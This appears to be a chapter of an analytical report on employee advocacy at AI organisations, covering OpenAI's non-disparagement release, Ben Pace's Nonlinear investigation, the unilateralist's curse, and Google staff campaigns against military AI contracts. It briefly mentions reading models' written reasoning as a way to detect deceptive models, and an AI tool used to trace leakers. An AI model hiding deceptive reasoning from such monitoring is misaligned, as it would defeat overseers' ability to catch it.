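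OpenAI gave way on the Thursday, six days after the first article. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company promised not to cancel vested equity, whether or not a person had signed, and to remove the clause from future paperwork. OpenAI also released former staff from their promises not to criticise it, except where it had made the same promise in return. NBC Los Angeles reported that OpenAI also said it would not enforce clauses against recruiting its staff. Kokotajlo could therefore keep the shares he had expected to lose.

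Publicity explains the timing of OpenAI's release of its former staff better than an internal review does, because the release came a day after Piper's second article. OpenAI may already have been planning a change. In a leaked memo quoted in Windows Central's *ChatGPT4o may have 5 new voices*, OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, wrote that "the team did catch this ~month ago". That would have been around the time Kokotajlo left, and his refusal may have drawn attention to the clause. But OpenAI did not release its former staff during that month.

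Several people shared the work. Kokotajlo gave up the money, which left him free to speak. Piper obtained documents, explained them to the public, and published a second article when the company's first answer was incomplete. Other people leaked the documents at some risk to themselves. Current staff, who also owned shares and would one day leave, complained to management.

The demand was also unusually easy to grant. If OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's equity, it gave up a threat but no money, and it could do that with a memo. An inquiry into FTX would have taken someone a year. The quick success at OpenAI is therefore weak evidence that a brave individual and a good reporter could have brought about an FTX inquiry.

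It is harder to say how complete the release was. According to a LessWrong post cited by AIWI, the agreements had bound more than 500 people, and only five had publicly confirmed their release. But most people have no reason to announce their release, and a forum participant in touch with many former employees said those employees had confirmed it privately. A larger gap, according to Bullock and Arnold, is that OpenAI's promise did not change the law that had allowed it to propose the agreements, so another AI company could still try similar terms.

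### The Nonlinear investigation

Ben Pace, who worked at Lightcone Infrastructure, had a task that took much longer. In March 2023 he was managing a shared office when two people from Nonlinear, a small nonprofit in the effective altruism community, came to visit. Someone at the office told him that two former employees had been treated very badly at Nonlinear.

Pace planned to post a one-paragraph warning in the office's chat. His source asked him not to, because the former employees were afraid of reprisals. At almost every later stage he wanted to share what he knew but found a good reason to wait. The former employees expected a weak accusation to change nothing and expose them to retaliation. Pace concluded that people would take the claims seriously only if he could vouch for them himself, so he began to investigate.

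In *Sharing Information About Nonlinear*, published that September, Pace described more than 30 hours of calls with 10 to 15 people who had dealt with the organisation. The former employees, whom he called Alice and Chloe, reported low pay, isolation and pressure to keep quiet. After publication, he paid each of them $5,000 of his own money for their time and courage.

In the post, Pace put the investigation at 100 to 200 hours. A week later he estimated that he had spent about 320 hours on it over six months. Habryka, Lightcone's head, later estimated that it had taken more than 1,000 hours, or roughly half a year of full-time work, including time from colleagues and outside helpers. Pace said he would probably not have started if he had known how long it would take.

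Many of the people Pace interviewed had worried about Nonlinear without knowing what to do about it, and some were relieved to tell somebody. Several readers had assumed that such problems were the job of the Community Health team at the Centre for Effective Altruism. Chana, a manager on that team, replied that it did not see pursuing justice as its mission and rarely published its findings, for reasons including the amount of time this took, confidentiality, and the wishes of the people who had come to it. Four interviewees would speak to Pace only if he promised not to pass their information to the team.

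Nonlinear disputed most of the post. Its co-founder Kat Woods replied in December 2023 with *Nonlinear's Evidence*, which is more than 70,000 words long according to *Practically A Book Review*, a third party's account of the dispute. Woods wrote that Pace had relied on two of Nonlinear's 21 employees and on misleadingly cropped screenshots. Pace had written, for example, that Chloe's salary was agreed verbally, but Nonlinear said it had a written contract and recordings of her job interviews. Pace had also reported that Alice could not live apart from the founders, but Nonlinear said she had done so for about half of the four months she worked there.

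Outsiders can judge the criticism of Pace's process more easily than they can judge the facts. Pace told readers that he had searched for negative information and not tried to give a balanced picture. After six months of work, he told Nonlinear's founders about the planned post less than a week before it was due, then spoke to them for three hours. He included a summary of their side that one founder called good. The founders asked for another week to collect evidence and threatened to sue for libel if he published without giving them time. Lightcone refused because it had promised its sources a publication date and saw the threat as intimidation. Two hours before publication, a longtime community member sent messages that contradicted one claim, and Lightcone decided it was too late to change the text.

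A critic from outside the movement worked with Habryka on a neutral description of this situation and asked three journalists about it, two of whom were the critic's employers. One would have delayed, and another said it depended on how quickly the group could produce evidence. The third said a story "isn't done until it's done" and warned against promising sources any publication date.

A week's delay would have been short compared with six months of investigation, and it would probably have allowed Pace to correct some errors before thousands of people read them. The sources' fear was a reason to protect them during that week, and perhaps to shorten it, but a weak reason to publish without reading the evidence. Pace had spent hundreds of hours with one side, so he was badly placed to decide whether he had heard enough from the other. Someone who had not done the interviews could have made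 that decision.

The investigation gave people information they would not otherwise have had, but it did not create an institution to handle the next case. Pace said he was returning to his usual work and warned readers not to assume that someone was now watching for such problems. He guessed that he would continue investigating if somebody paid Lightcone about $800,000 a year.

### When one person's mistake is enough

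Nonlinear's supporters and Pace's could agree that a single person's judgement had large consequences for others. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) analysed such situations in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, where several people who all want what is best for everyone can each take some step alone. If each relies on their own judgement, somebody will take the step more often than is good for the group.

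Suppose the step would do harm, and each of 20 people has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking it would do good. The chance that all 20 get it right is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so there is about a 64% chance that at least one person goes ahead. This assumes their errors are independent. If they all read the same misleading report, they are more likely to be wrong together.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares the curse to the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated the item's value. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Unilateralist's curse* gives the introduction of rabbits to Australia as an example and lists three remedies: deciding as a group, talking to the others before acting, and adopting a custom of deferring to them.

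The curse is compatible with the volunteer's dilemma, in which too few people act, because the burden of acting falls on different people in each case. Posting an accusation takes a few minutes, and if it is false, most of the harm falls on somebody else, so the most confident person will post it. Everyone waits for someone else to check the accusation, because checking takes hundreds of hours and mostly benefits other people. Pace's investigation involved both problems. He could have posted his one-paragraph warning quickly and alone, but finding out whether he should took 320 hours of work.

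Requiring several people to agree before anyone acts reduces mistakes, but it can also stop useful work. In the table, 5% of the 20 people misjudge the harmful act, half would take on a good act that is easy, and 10% would take on a demanding one.

| People who must take part | Harmful act happens | Good, cheap act happens | Good, costly act happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | Over 99% | 88% |
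| 2 | 26% | Over 99% | 61% |
| 3 | 8% | Over 99% | 32% |

Requiring three people to take part would prevent most of the mistakes and almost none of the good acts that take little effort. It would also prevent most of the good acts that take a lot of work, because few people are willing to do it. The solution is to ask the other two only for their judgement. One person can spend 300 hours on an investigation and then show it to two others, who can block publication if they think it isn't ready. If they are about as good at judging as everybody else, the chance of a harmful publication stays low, and the work still needs only one volunteer.

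*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* adds that sensible people would learn from what others have done. If 19 colleagues could have acted and haven't, someone considering the same act should wonder whether they know a reason not to. How much to infer depends on how much effort the act takes. Suppose an act is equally likely to be good or bad. If it takes little effort, and each colleague would have done it 30% of the time if it were good and 5% of the time if it were bad, their inaction reduces the chance that it is good from 50% to about 0.3%. If it takes so much effort that those rates are only 2% and 0.1%, the chance falls only to 41%. Nobody had investigated Nonlinear in depth before Pace did, and the amount of work involved is enough to explain why.

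The theory can also become an excuse. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* observes that people tend to bring it up when they want to stop someone else from acting. A leader can easily call a critic a unilateralist. It helps to ask who would suffer if the critic turned out to be wrong. If Kokotajlo's refusal to sign had been a mistake, he and his family would have suffered nearly all of the harm, so he had little reason to seek anyone's permission.

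### Exhaustion, retaliation and the loudest voice

Advocates often underestimate the work, and then feel unable to stop because other people are relying on them. Pace said he did not want to let down his two main sources. He later thought he could have offered them a fixed number of hours and published only if he was convinced by the end. Such a limit is easier to set at the beginning, and it also shows colleagues how much work is left if they want to continue. When an advocate has already worked a hundred hours unpaid, a funder can keep them going by paying for the next hundred.

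Retaliation can last longer than the dispute. AIWI describes the case of Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla and was then put under surveillance. He brought two legal cases and won both, receiving about £10,000, but he is still unemployed. Three of AIWI's other named whistleblowers have founded organisations, and one still works for the company he criticised. Staying anonymous reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. According to AIWI, OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT that compared leaked news stories with internal messages and documents to work out which employees had access to the information.

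AIWI advises insiders to see a lawyer before they raise a concern, even internally, because what they have already signed affects how well the law protects them. Money would also help. *AI and integrity*, an EA Forum post written after the OpenAI affair, proposes that donors replace half of what whistleblowers lose. Under that rule, Kokotajlo could have counted on about $1 million. Such an offer might persuade people with families to support, but it would also make them less convincing. Jacob Coxon had given up his shares, so he could tell Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation for Anthropic. A critic paid by a donor would have to answer questions about the donor. Donors could reduce this problem by paying only after an independent panel has confirmed the loss, and by paying regardless of what the critic goes on to say.

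A campaign that depends on one person can end when that person falls ill, changes jobs or accepts a settlement. The advocate can guard against this with little effort by keeping a shared record of who promised what and by when, and by taking a second person to important meetings so that the decision-maker knows them both. Confidential sources make this harder, because they may trust only the person they first spoke to. Pace, for example, could not hand over his promises of secrecy along with his published findings.

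Persistence can also distort an organisation's priorities. A manager who gives way to whoever asks most often will neglect people who are too busy, junior or frightened to ask. The advocate may be wrong about what colleagues want, or may be too attached to one solution to accept a better one. Decision-makers can reduce these risks by asking how many of the affected staff support the request and checking with a few of them privately. They can also reserve some time for issues that rank high on average in a staff survey, even if nobody has lobbied for them.

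### One advocate or a small team

Some changes happen without a persistent advocate. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff forced their board to give way in five days, when almost everyone at the company cared intensely about the same demand. Where concern is moderate and the work takes months, someone has to draft documents and remind people, and Mintrom's comparison of states suggests that a determined person makes change more likely.

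The advocate doesn't have to be the same person throughout. At OpenAI, one person gave up the most and another published the documents, and one of the two worked outside the company. A small team can also correct its members' mistakes, as Pace's critics wished someone had done for him, and it lasts longer than one person. If each of three people has a 60% chance of still being active after a year, the chance that at least one is active is about 94%.

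But a team brings back the volunteer's dilemma, so its members need to agree on who is responsible for the next step, when it is due, and who will take over if that person stops. Relying on a single advocate is the simplest way to make sure someone is responsible. It is often the only way available, because others may not volunteer until the first advocate has something to show them.

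## Google and military AI, 2018 to 2026

Even when a well-organised team wins a promise from a company, the company can later withdraw it. Google staff have run two large campaigns against military uses of its AI. In 2018 they got the company to leave a Pentagon project and publish principles that ruled out AI weapons, but Google dropped that rule in 2025. In 2026 Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent months trying to stop a new Pentagon contract, but Google signed it.

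### Project Maven and the AI principles

Project Maven used AI to analyse video from surveillance drones, which could help the military pick out targets. The Intercept (2018) reported that Google had tried to conceal its part in the project by working through another contractor, ECS Federal. Executives played down the contract as worth only $9 million, although the company expected the work to grow to $250 million a year.

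In the spring of 2018, about 4,000 employees signed a petition asking for a policy that Google would never build "warfare technology", and several resigned. About two months later, Google announced that it would let the contract lapse. It then published AI principles listing applications it would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose was to injure people and surveillance that violated international norms. This was less than the petitioners had asked for, because Google said it would keep working with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training.

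The principles soon seemed to have an effect. In October 2018, Google cited them when it declined to compete for the Pentagon's largest cloud computing contract (Detrick, 2018, *Google Passes on a $10 Billion Pentagon Cloud Contract*). But AIwire (2018) pointed out that Google also lacked the certifications to handle classified data, so it might not have won anyway.

Pentagon officials were angry about Maven. The Center for Public Integrity's *The Pentagon tries to win hearts and minds in Silicon Valley* quotes an admission, in an internal memo sent to about 50 defence officials that June, that the department had "stumbled unprepared into a contest over the strategic narrative". The petitioners changed what Google did, but they did not stop the military from using AI to analyse drone video, and the project continued without Google. Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*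 reports that Palantir took over the work, which has since grown into a $13 billion programme. Other accounts name Amazon and Microsoft as the successors.

### Why the promise did not last

On 4 February 2025, Google removed the prohibitions on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Demis Hassabis, then Google DeepMind's chief executive, co-wrote the post announcing the change. The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal* reports that the company explained the change by citing "a global competition taking place for AI leadership".

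Google's 2018 AI principles were a voluntary policy, so the company could change them. The petitioners had no contract they could enforce, and no regulator was checking whether Google kept its promise. If Google withdrew the promise, it would face only whatever trouble its staff and customers chose to make at the time.

That might have been enough if conditions had stayed the same. In 2018 Google was giving up one small contract and some possible future ones. In December 2022 it won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud programme, and by 2025 it was competing with OpenAI and others to sell general-purpose AI models. The same model can summarise emails and analyse intelligence, so a ban on military uses would have covered part of Google's main product.

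Google DeepMind's own promises lasted no better. The terms on which Google bought DeepMind in 2014 ruled out military use of its technology. DeepMind's founders could object if Google broke those terms, which should have made them harder to escape than a policy. But the founders had become Google executives, and one of them helped announce the 2025 change. In 2018 DeepMind, Hassabis and Jeff Dean, later Google's chief scientist, also signed a public pledge not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. The pledge had more than 5,000 signers and no penalty for breaking it.

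GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind* describes a May 2024 letter in which about 200 DeepMind workers, roughly 5% of its staff, urged the company to drop its military contracts. The company did not do so, and Google deleted its ban on AI weapons nine months after the letter.

The 2018 concession still lasted more than six and a half years, longer than many employees stay at a technology company. Staff who win a voluntary policy gain time to seek a contract term or a law before the company changes its mind. Google's petitioners went back to their jobs, and no organisation took over the task of making the principles binding.

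### The appeal to an AI ethics association

Turner's campaign began with immigration enforcement. In January 2026, federal immigration officers killed two people in Minneapolis, and he learned that Google sold cloud services to the agencies involved. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, he describes how he tried to end those sales and then to prevent a military deal. He is the only source for much of what he reports about private conversations, and he says readers can't check his characterisations and should weigh them accordingly.

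Google had already ignored a large petition about immigration enforcement, so Turner looked for someone whose departure would hurt the company. He chose Dean, who had publicly condemned one of the killings. On 9 February he wrote to Dean, who suggested emailing the chief executives of Google, Google DeepMind and Google Cloud. Turner did so and none of them replied, but Dean agreed to have lunch with him in March.

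Before they could meet, the Pentagon gave Anthropic two days to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. It wanted AI companies to accept "all lawful use" of their models. Turner read about the ultimatum on 25 February in Paris, where he was attending a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), a nonprofit founded in 2024. Turner had worked in the laboratory of Stuart Russell, who chairs IASEAI's steering committee and had campaigned against autonomous weapons for over a decade.

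Turner asked Yoshua Bengio for a public statement, but Bengio's office declined without giving a reason. According to Turner, Russell agreed to make a statement, seek one from IASEAI, and try to recruit Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another prominent AI researcher. At the closing session, Russell called the Pentagon's threat an "extortion racket" and mentioned polling the members. Mark Nitzberg, the interim executive director, asked for a show of hands, and almost everyone supported a statement defending Anthropic's right to refuse.

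Turner paid $75 to join the association so that he could vote. Nitzberg had told him that the poll would close on Thursday night. If two-thirds of members agreed, Russell would sign a statement for the association, and otherwise he would sign one personally. The poll never opened and no statement appeared. Nitzberg gave several reasons, including that there was too little time before Friday's deadline and that Anthropic had by then refused to give way. He later refunded the $75.

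Russell had said from the start that a statement before the deadline would depend on having time. However, Google did not sign for another two months, and Turner spent much of that period asking Nitzberg for smaller favors, such as a private introduction to someone senior at Google, but got none. Neither Russell nor the association seems to have replied publicly to Turner's account, so their side is missing. They may have had legal or political reasons they did not want to discuss. Turner recorded Russell's remarks at the closing session, so the public promise is better documented than what people told Turner in private.

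### The petition to Jeff Dean and the court brief

Turner was also organising inside Google. On 26 February he posted in a Google DeepMind discussion channel, urging the company to "stand strong with Anthropic". More than 125 people responded with a heart. He believed Google disapproved of direct organising in its large channels, so he noted who had reacted and privately invited them to sign a petition.

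In the petition, employees asked Dean to do everything in his power to stop any deal that crossed Anthropic's two red lines. Turner says it gathered about 250 signatures from Google DeepMind and Google's research division within a day or two. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines* cites a *New York Times* figure of more than 100, perhaps from an earlier count. To improve their chances, the signers asked for protection from surveillance only for Americans and put their concern for everyone else in a footnote. Turner later regretted conceding this before negotiations began.

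The petition was unusual because it was addressed to Dean, who couldn't grant it. Turner thought Dean already cared about the issue but didn't feel responsible for it, and wanted him to know how many colleagues would support him. Several senior employees also indicated they would join Dean if he confronted Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. But Turner didn't want the plan to depend on them, because he expected Google to break up any larger coalition with retention bonuses.

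In early March, Anthropic sued over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk. More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind filed an amicus brief, a document in which outsiders offer a court their views. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) confirms that Dean signed it and notes that the employees signed in a personal capacity. Turner says he recruited Dean and was responsible for 8 of the 18 signatures from Google DeepMind. He also urged Google's lawyers to file a brief for the company. They did not, but Microsoft filed one.

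On 18 March, in a passage Turner quotes, the *New York Times* reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google. They remembered Maven, and a former official said the brief had added to their concern that Google might back out again, an effect its signers may not have expected. The report supports Turner's belief that he made the Pentagon more hesitant, but it doesn't show how much of the hesitation came from the brief. Officials who doubted Google's reliability could also have responded by insisting on a contract that gave the company no veto, rather than by accepting limits.

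### The oversight proposal

Turner expected that if Dean confronted Pichai, Pichai would ask what terms would satisfy him. "Don't sign a bad deal" would be too vague an answer. So Turner used his holidays to write 25 pages of contract language and company rules, and had experts in military and surveillance law comment on them. He later published a generic version as *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*.

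The published version has two standards. Under the first, an identifiable person must make an independent judgement before a system that uses the company's AI applies force to a target. Missiles that intercept other missiles are exempt. A system also fails the standard if it recommends targets too fast for anyone to evaluate them properly, even if a human is nominally in charge. The second standard forbids using AI to turn bulk data into profiles or risk scores of people whom investigators have not already identified as suspects.

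The chief scientist would appoint a seven-person body to judge whether contracts met the standards, but the body could not block a contract. An annual report to all the company's AI staff would state how often the chief executive had overridden the body's findings. The company could change or dissolve the body only after giving staff 30 days' notice and disclosing any unresolved findings. Turner wanted to make sure nobody could remove this policy as quietly as Google had removed its principles.

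He tried to make the proposal easy for managers to accept. The sales side would get two of the seven seats, most contracts would go ahead without prior review, and a review would normally take no more than ten business days. He also included a few provisions he was willing to bargain away.

These concessions made the proposal easier for Google to adopt, but the Pentagon would still have found the terms hard to accept. Google would keep the ability to monitor its AI and suspend the service wherever a military system might select targets or profile people. Classified networks are cut off from the internet, and the Pentagon had demanded that Google allow all lawful uses. Turner agrees that the Pentagon would have refused. He thought Google could then have turned down the deal, so the proposal was in practice a way to refuse while offering a reasonable alternative.

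On 17 March Turner had lunch with Dean and suggested that Dean lead the review body. Dean did not take up the idea, and Turner has kept the rest of their conversation private. On 1 April he messaged Hassabis directly, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. They did not respond at first. After a reminder, one of them referred him to more junior colleagues, who seemed enthusiastic but said he would not hear back for months.

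Turner returned to the senior staff, explained that a contract might come sooner, and offered to fly from San Francisco to London to answer questions. They never gave him an assessment, though he allows that there may have been a legitimate reason. *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* mentions an initial review by junior staff, which makes it slightly milder than Turner's claim elsewhere that the proposal went unevaluated.

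### The April letter and the contract

In March, senior managers had assured Turner that Google's leaders shared his concerns and wouldn't accept an "all lawful use" deal. He circulated a memo explaining why he thought they would accept one, citing Google's government contracts and its exposure to antitrust cases. He doesn't think the memo persuaded anyone. The assurances may have been sincere, but they gave people who might have objected a reason to wait.

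On Monday 27 April, more than 600 employees published a letter asking Pichai to refuse all classified military work. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reports that over 20 directors and vice presidents were among them. About a third of the signers withheld their names for fear of retaliation. Turner had no objection to some classified work, but he signed because he preferred a full ban to having no limit.

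Google confirmed the next day that it had agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". Turner had learned of the deal at 11.45 p.m. through a group chat, and says that Google never announced it internally.

The contract includes wording that the AI "should not be used for" mass surveillance in the United States, or for autonomous weapons without suitable human control. But it gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions, and Google must help adjust its safety settings at the government's request. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), legal experts compared these terms with OpenAI's. Charlie Bullock of LawAI said that OpenAI's contract seemed to include some guarantee against certain kinds of mass surveillance, but Google's did not. He added that OpenAI had published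 only part of its contract, so unpublished clauses might undermine the guarantee.

Google would also have trouble knowing whether the Pentagon was following the advice in the contract, because it can't see how people use its models on a network cut off from its own. Turner also feared that nobody at a classified military site would be trained to read the reasoning that models write out before they answer, which is one way AI companies try to detect deceptive models.

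He left on 9 June without another job. He knew of one other person who had left over the deal, René Mayrhofer, a director of Android security.

### Where each attempt stopped

The table places the attempts on the six-step path from private concern to lasting change.

| Attempt | Step at which it stopped | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 petition | Holding | Anyone outside Google who could enforce the principles |
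| IASEAI poll | Aggregation | A vote that would have turned a show of hands into a public position |
| Petition to Dean | Reaching a decision-maker | Any public sign that Dean made the demand a condition of staying |
| Oversight proposal | Ownership | A manager with the authority and willingness to take it on |
| April letter | None, since it reached Pichai and he refused | Leverage |

The court brief doesn't fit this path, because its signers were asking a judge to protect Anthropic and not asking Google for anything.

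Turner drafted the proposal, consulted experts and kept sending reminders, but he couldn't put it on Pichai's agenda. The policy staff might have done so, but delegation works only if the people given a task have a reason to finish it. These staff had other work, and Hassabis had asked them only for an evaluation. If he had asked for an answer by 15 April, they would have had to accept the proposal, reject it or explain the delay.

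### Google's reasons and the Pentagon's

Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military. Managers stressed that the company was providing access to its commercial models on standard industry terms, not building weapons. OpenAI and xAI had agreed to similar terms before Google signed.

Hassabis had defended military work before the 2026 deal. He said the world had become more dangerous, nobody could assume democratic values would prevail, and AI companies therefore needed to work with governments. He also insisted that "nothing's changed about our principles", because the fundamental test had always been whether the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. Turner objected that the old principles had named things Google would not do, whatever the benefits, and he is right that the text changed. Hassabis's argument about democracy is stronger, but it supports selling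 AI to the military in general and doesn't explain why the limits on its use had to be optional.

Pentagon officials described the limits similarly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*. They say they don't want to use AI for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, but won't let private companies have the final say. This position has a serious democratic argument behind it, since voters can remove a government but not a company's chief executive. The argument is weaker where the law lags behind the technology. For example, the government can lawfully buy people's location and financial records from data brokers, and AI could combine them into detailed profiles of millions of people who aren't suspected of anything.

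Colleagues and outside observers mostly sympathised with Turner, though they disagreed about whom to blame. Mowshowitz, in *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*, asked readers not to focus on Dean, who had gone further than almost anyone else. He was harsher about Hassabis, because he could have accepted that Pichai had overruled Hassabis, but not the claim that the principles were intact. Andreas Kirsch, who still worked at Google DeepMind, wrote that all the safeguards promised in 2014 had gone. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reports that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, said the company had responded to staff concerns by encouraging employees to trust its leaders, "but it's all left very broad".

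Some readers of Turner's essay were more sceptical. One thought he had asked people to use power they didn't have, because no administration would leave its access to the best AI models to chance. Another suggested that a company in Google's position does more good by agreeing in public and then complying slowly and badly. Turner replied that Google had promised to adjust its safeguards on request, which left little room for that, and that he saw nobody in its leadership who wanted to try.

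### The drone-swarm bid that Google withdrew

Google did refuse one military project in 2026. On 11 February, after its proposal had advanced, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build technology that would let commanders direct swarms of autonomous drones by voice. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) cites company records showing that the decision followed an internal ethics review.

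Google officially blamed its withdrawal on a lack of "resourcing". BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms* quotes a spokesperson who said the company wanted to focus on work "where our models are most effective". The records show that Google withdrew after the ethics review, but they don't prove that the review caused the withdrawal. Still, a company that wants to keep a customer has a good reason not to tell it that the work was unethical, and the review is at least as plausible an explanation as a shortage of staff.

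If the review did stop the bid, a few people with a formal role achieved what hundreds of signatures did not. They had to judge a specific project before Google went any further, and someone was waiting for their answer. Turner's proposal would have created a similar process for contracts that give the military general access to a model. Such contracts are harder to review because nobody at Google knows in advance what the customer will do. The Pentagon might still use Gemini to help design a drone swarm without any bid coming before the reviewers.

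People also disagree about which projects are acceptable. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reports that Anthropic entered the same contest while it was defending its limits on autonomous weapons. A company can therefore maintain one limit and still compete for work that another company's reviewers may have rejected.

### Why the two campaigns ended differently

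Several conditions changed between the campaigns, and most of them made it harder for staff to win.

| | 2018 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | About 4,000 | Just over 600 when Google signed, about 1,000 a week later |
| Share of Alphabet's workforce | About 5% | About 0.3%, later 0.5% |
| Time from petition to decision | About two months | One day |
| Known cost of refusing | A small contract and the Pentagon's anger | Possibly the same treatment as Anthropic |

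The second petition was much smaller, partly because many employees did not know about the negotiations. A Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan that some colleagues had not heard of the letter, because the company had never clearly told staff about the deal. With two months to collect names after a public announcement, the organisers would probably have gathered more than 600.

Google's managers had learned from the 2018 protest over Maven. Laura Nolan, a former employee who resigned over the project, told *Fortune* that the company afterwards closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder. Some secrecy predated these changes. In April 2018, during the protest, Defense One's *Google is Pursuing the Pentagon's Giant Cloud Contract Quietly* (2018) reported that Google feared a staff revolt over its next bid.

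Laura Nolan also thought that layoffs had weakened employees' bargaining power, though AI researchers still had other options. Turner, for example, declined an approach from OpenAI's safety team. The labour market helps explain why an ordinary engineer might hesitate to sign in 2026, but it is a weaker explanation for why so few senior researchers threatened to resign.

Competition is a weaker explanation than it first appears. Google could argue in 2026 that rivals would supply the Pentagon if it refused, but other companies had also been ready to take over Maven in 2018. By 2026, however, several firms were selling similar general-purpose models to the whole department, so Google risked losing a much larger customer if it refused. Google had already supplied Gemini to the Pentagon's three million personnel on unclassified systems.

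Political pressure had grown even more. The Pentagon had just shown with Anthropic what could happen to a company that refused, and Google had government contracts and antitrust cases to worry about. Anthropic survived, and a judge later called its designation "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". But by September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from the company, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. Still, OpenAI faced the same government and seems to have won slightly better terms, so pressure can explain why Google signed but not why it accepted such weak wording.

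Turner's explanation is that nobody with enough leverage used it. He believes Dean could have stopped the deal, and that a threat to leave would have won at least one binding term. Since the contract has none, he infers that Dean never made the threat. The inference is reasonable but not strong. Suppose someone had beforehand put the chance of Dean making the threat at 30%, and the chance that a threat would win a binding term at 50%. Learning that the contract has none should lower the 30% only to about 18%. Pichai might also have preferred losing Dean to fighting the government.

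Dean did leave Google in August, after 27 years. SiliconANGLE's *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams* (2026) reports that he was starting a company with a colleague, with investment from Google, and that Pichai said they were parting on good terms. Turner welcomed the departure as consistent with Dean's 2018 pledge, but acknowledged that no public information connected it to the Pentagon deal. Hassabis gave up daily control of Google DeepMind in the same reshuffle. Alphabet's shares fell by around 5%, according to Fortune (2026). Investors evidently thought these two people mattered, though we can't tell how much of the fall was due to each.

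The 2018 campaign succeeded without any known threat from a star researcher, so the lack of one can't fully explain why the later outcome was different. By then, Google faced worse consequences for refusing military work. This is the most convincing single explanation, because those consequences affected Pichai directly and Anthropic's experience made them obvious. Google's secrecy then left staff little time to make accepting the work more damaging to the company. A threat from Dean might have made it damaging enough, but nobody outside Google can tell whether he made one.

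Some Google DeepMind staff have since sought a stronger guarantee than a petition can win. British employees voted to unionise a week after the Pentagon contract became public, and *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) linked the two. The organisers want a contractual right to refuse projects, which would not prevent Google from selling Gemini to the Pentagon but which Google could not remove just by publishing a blog post.
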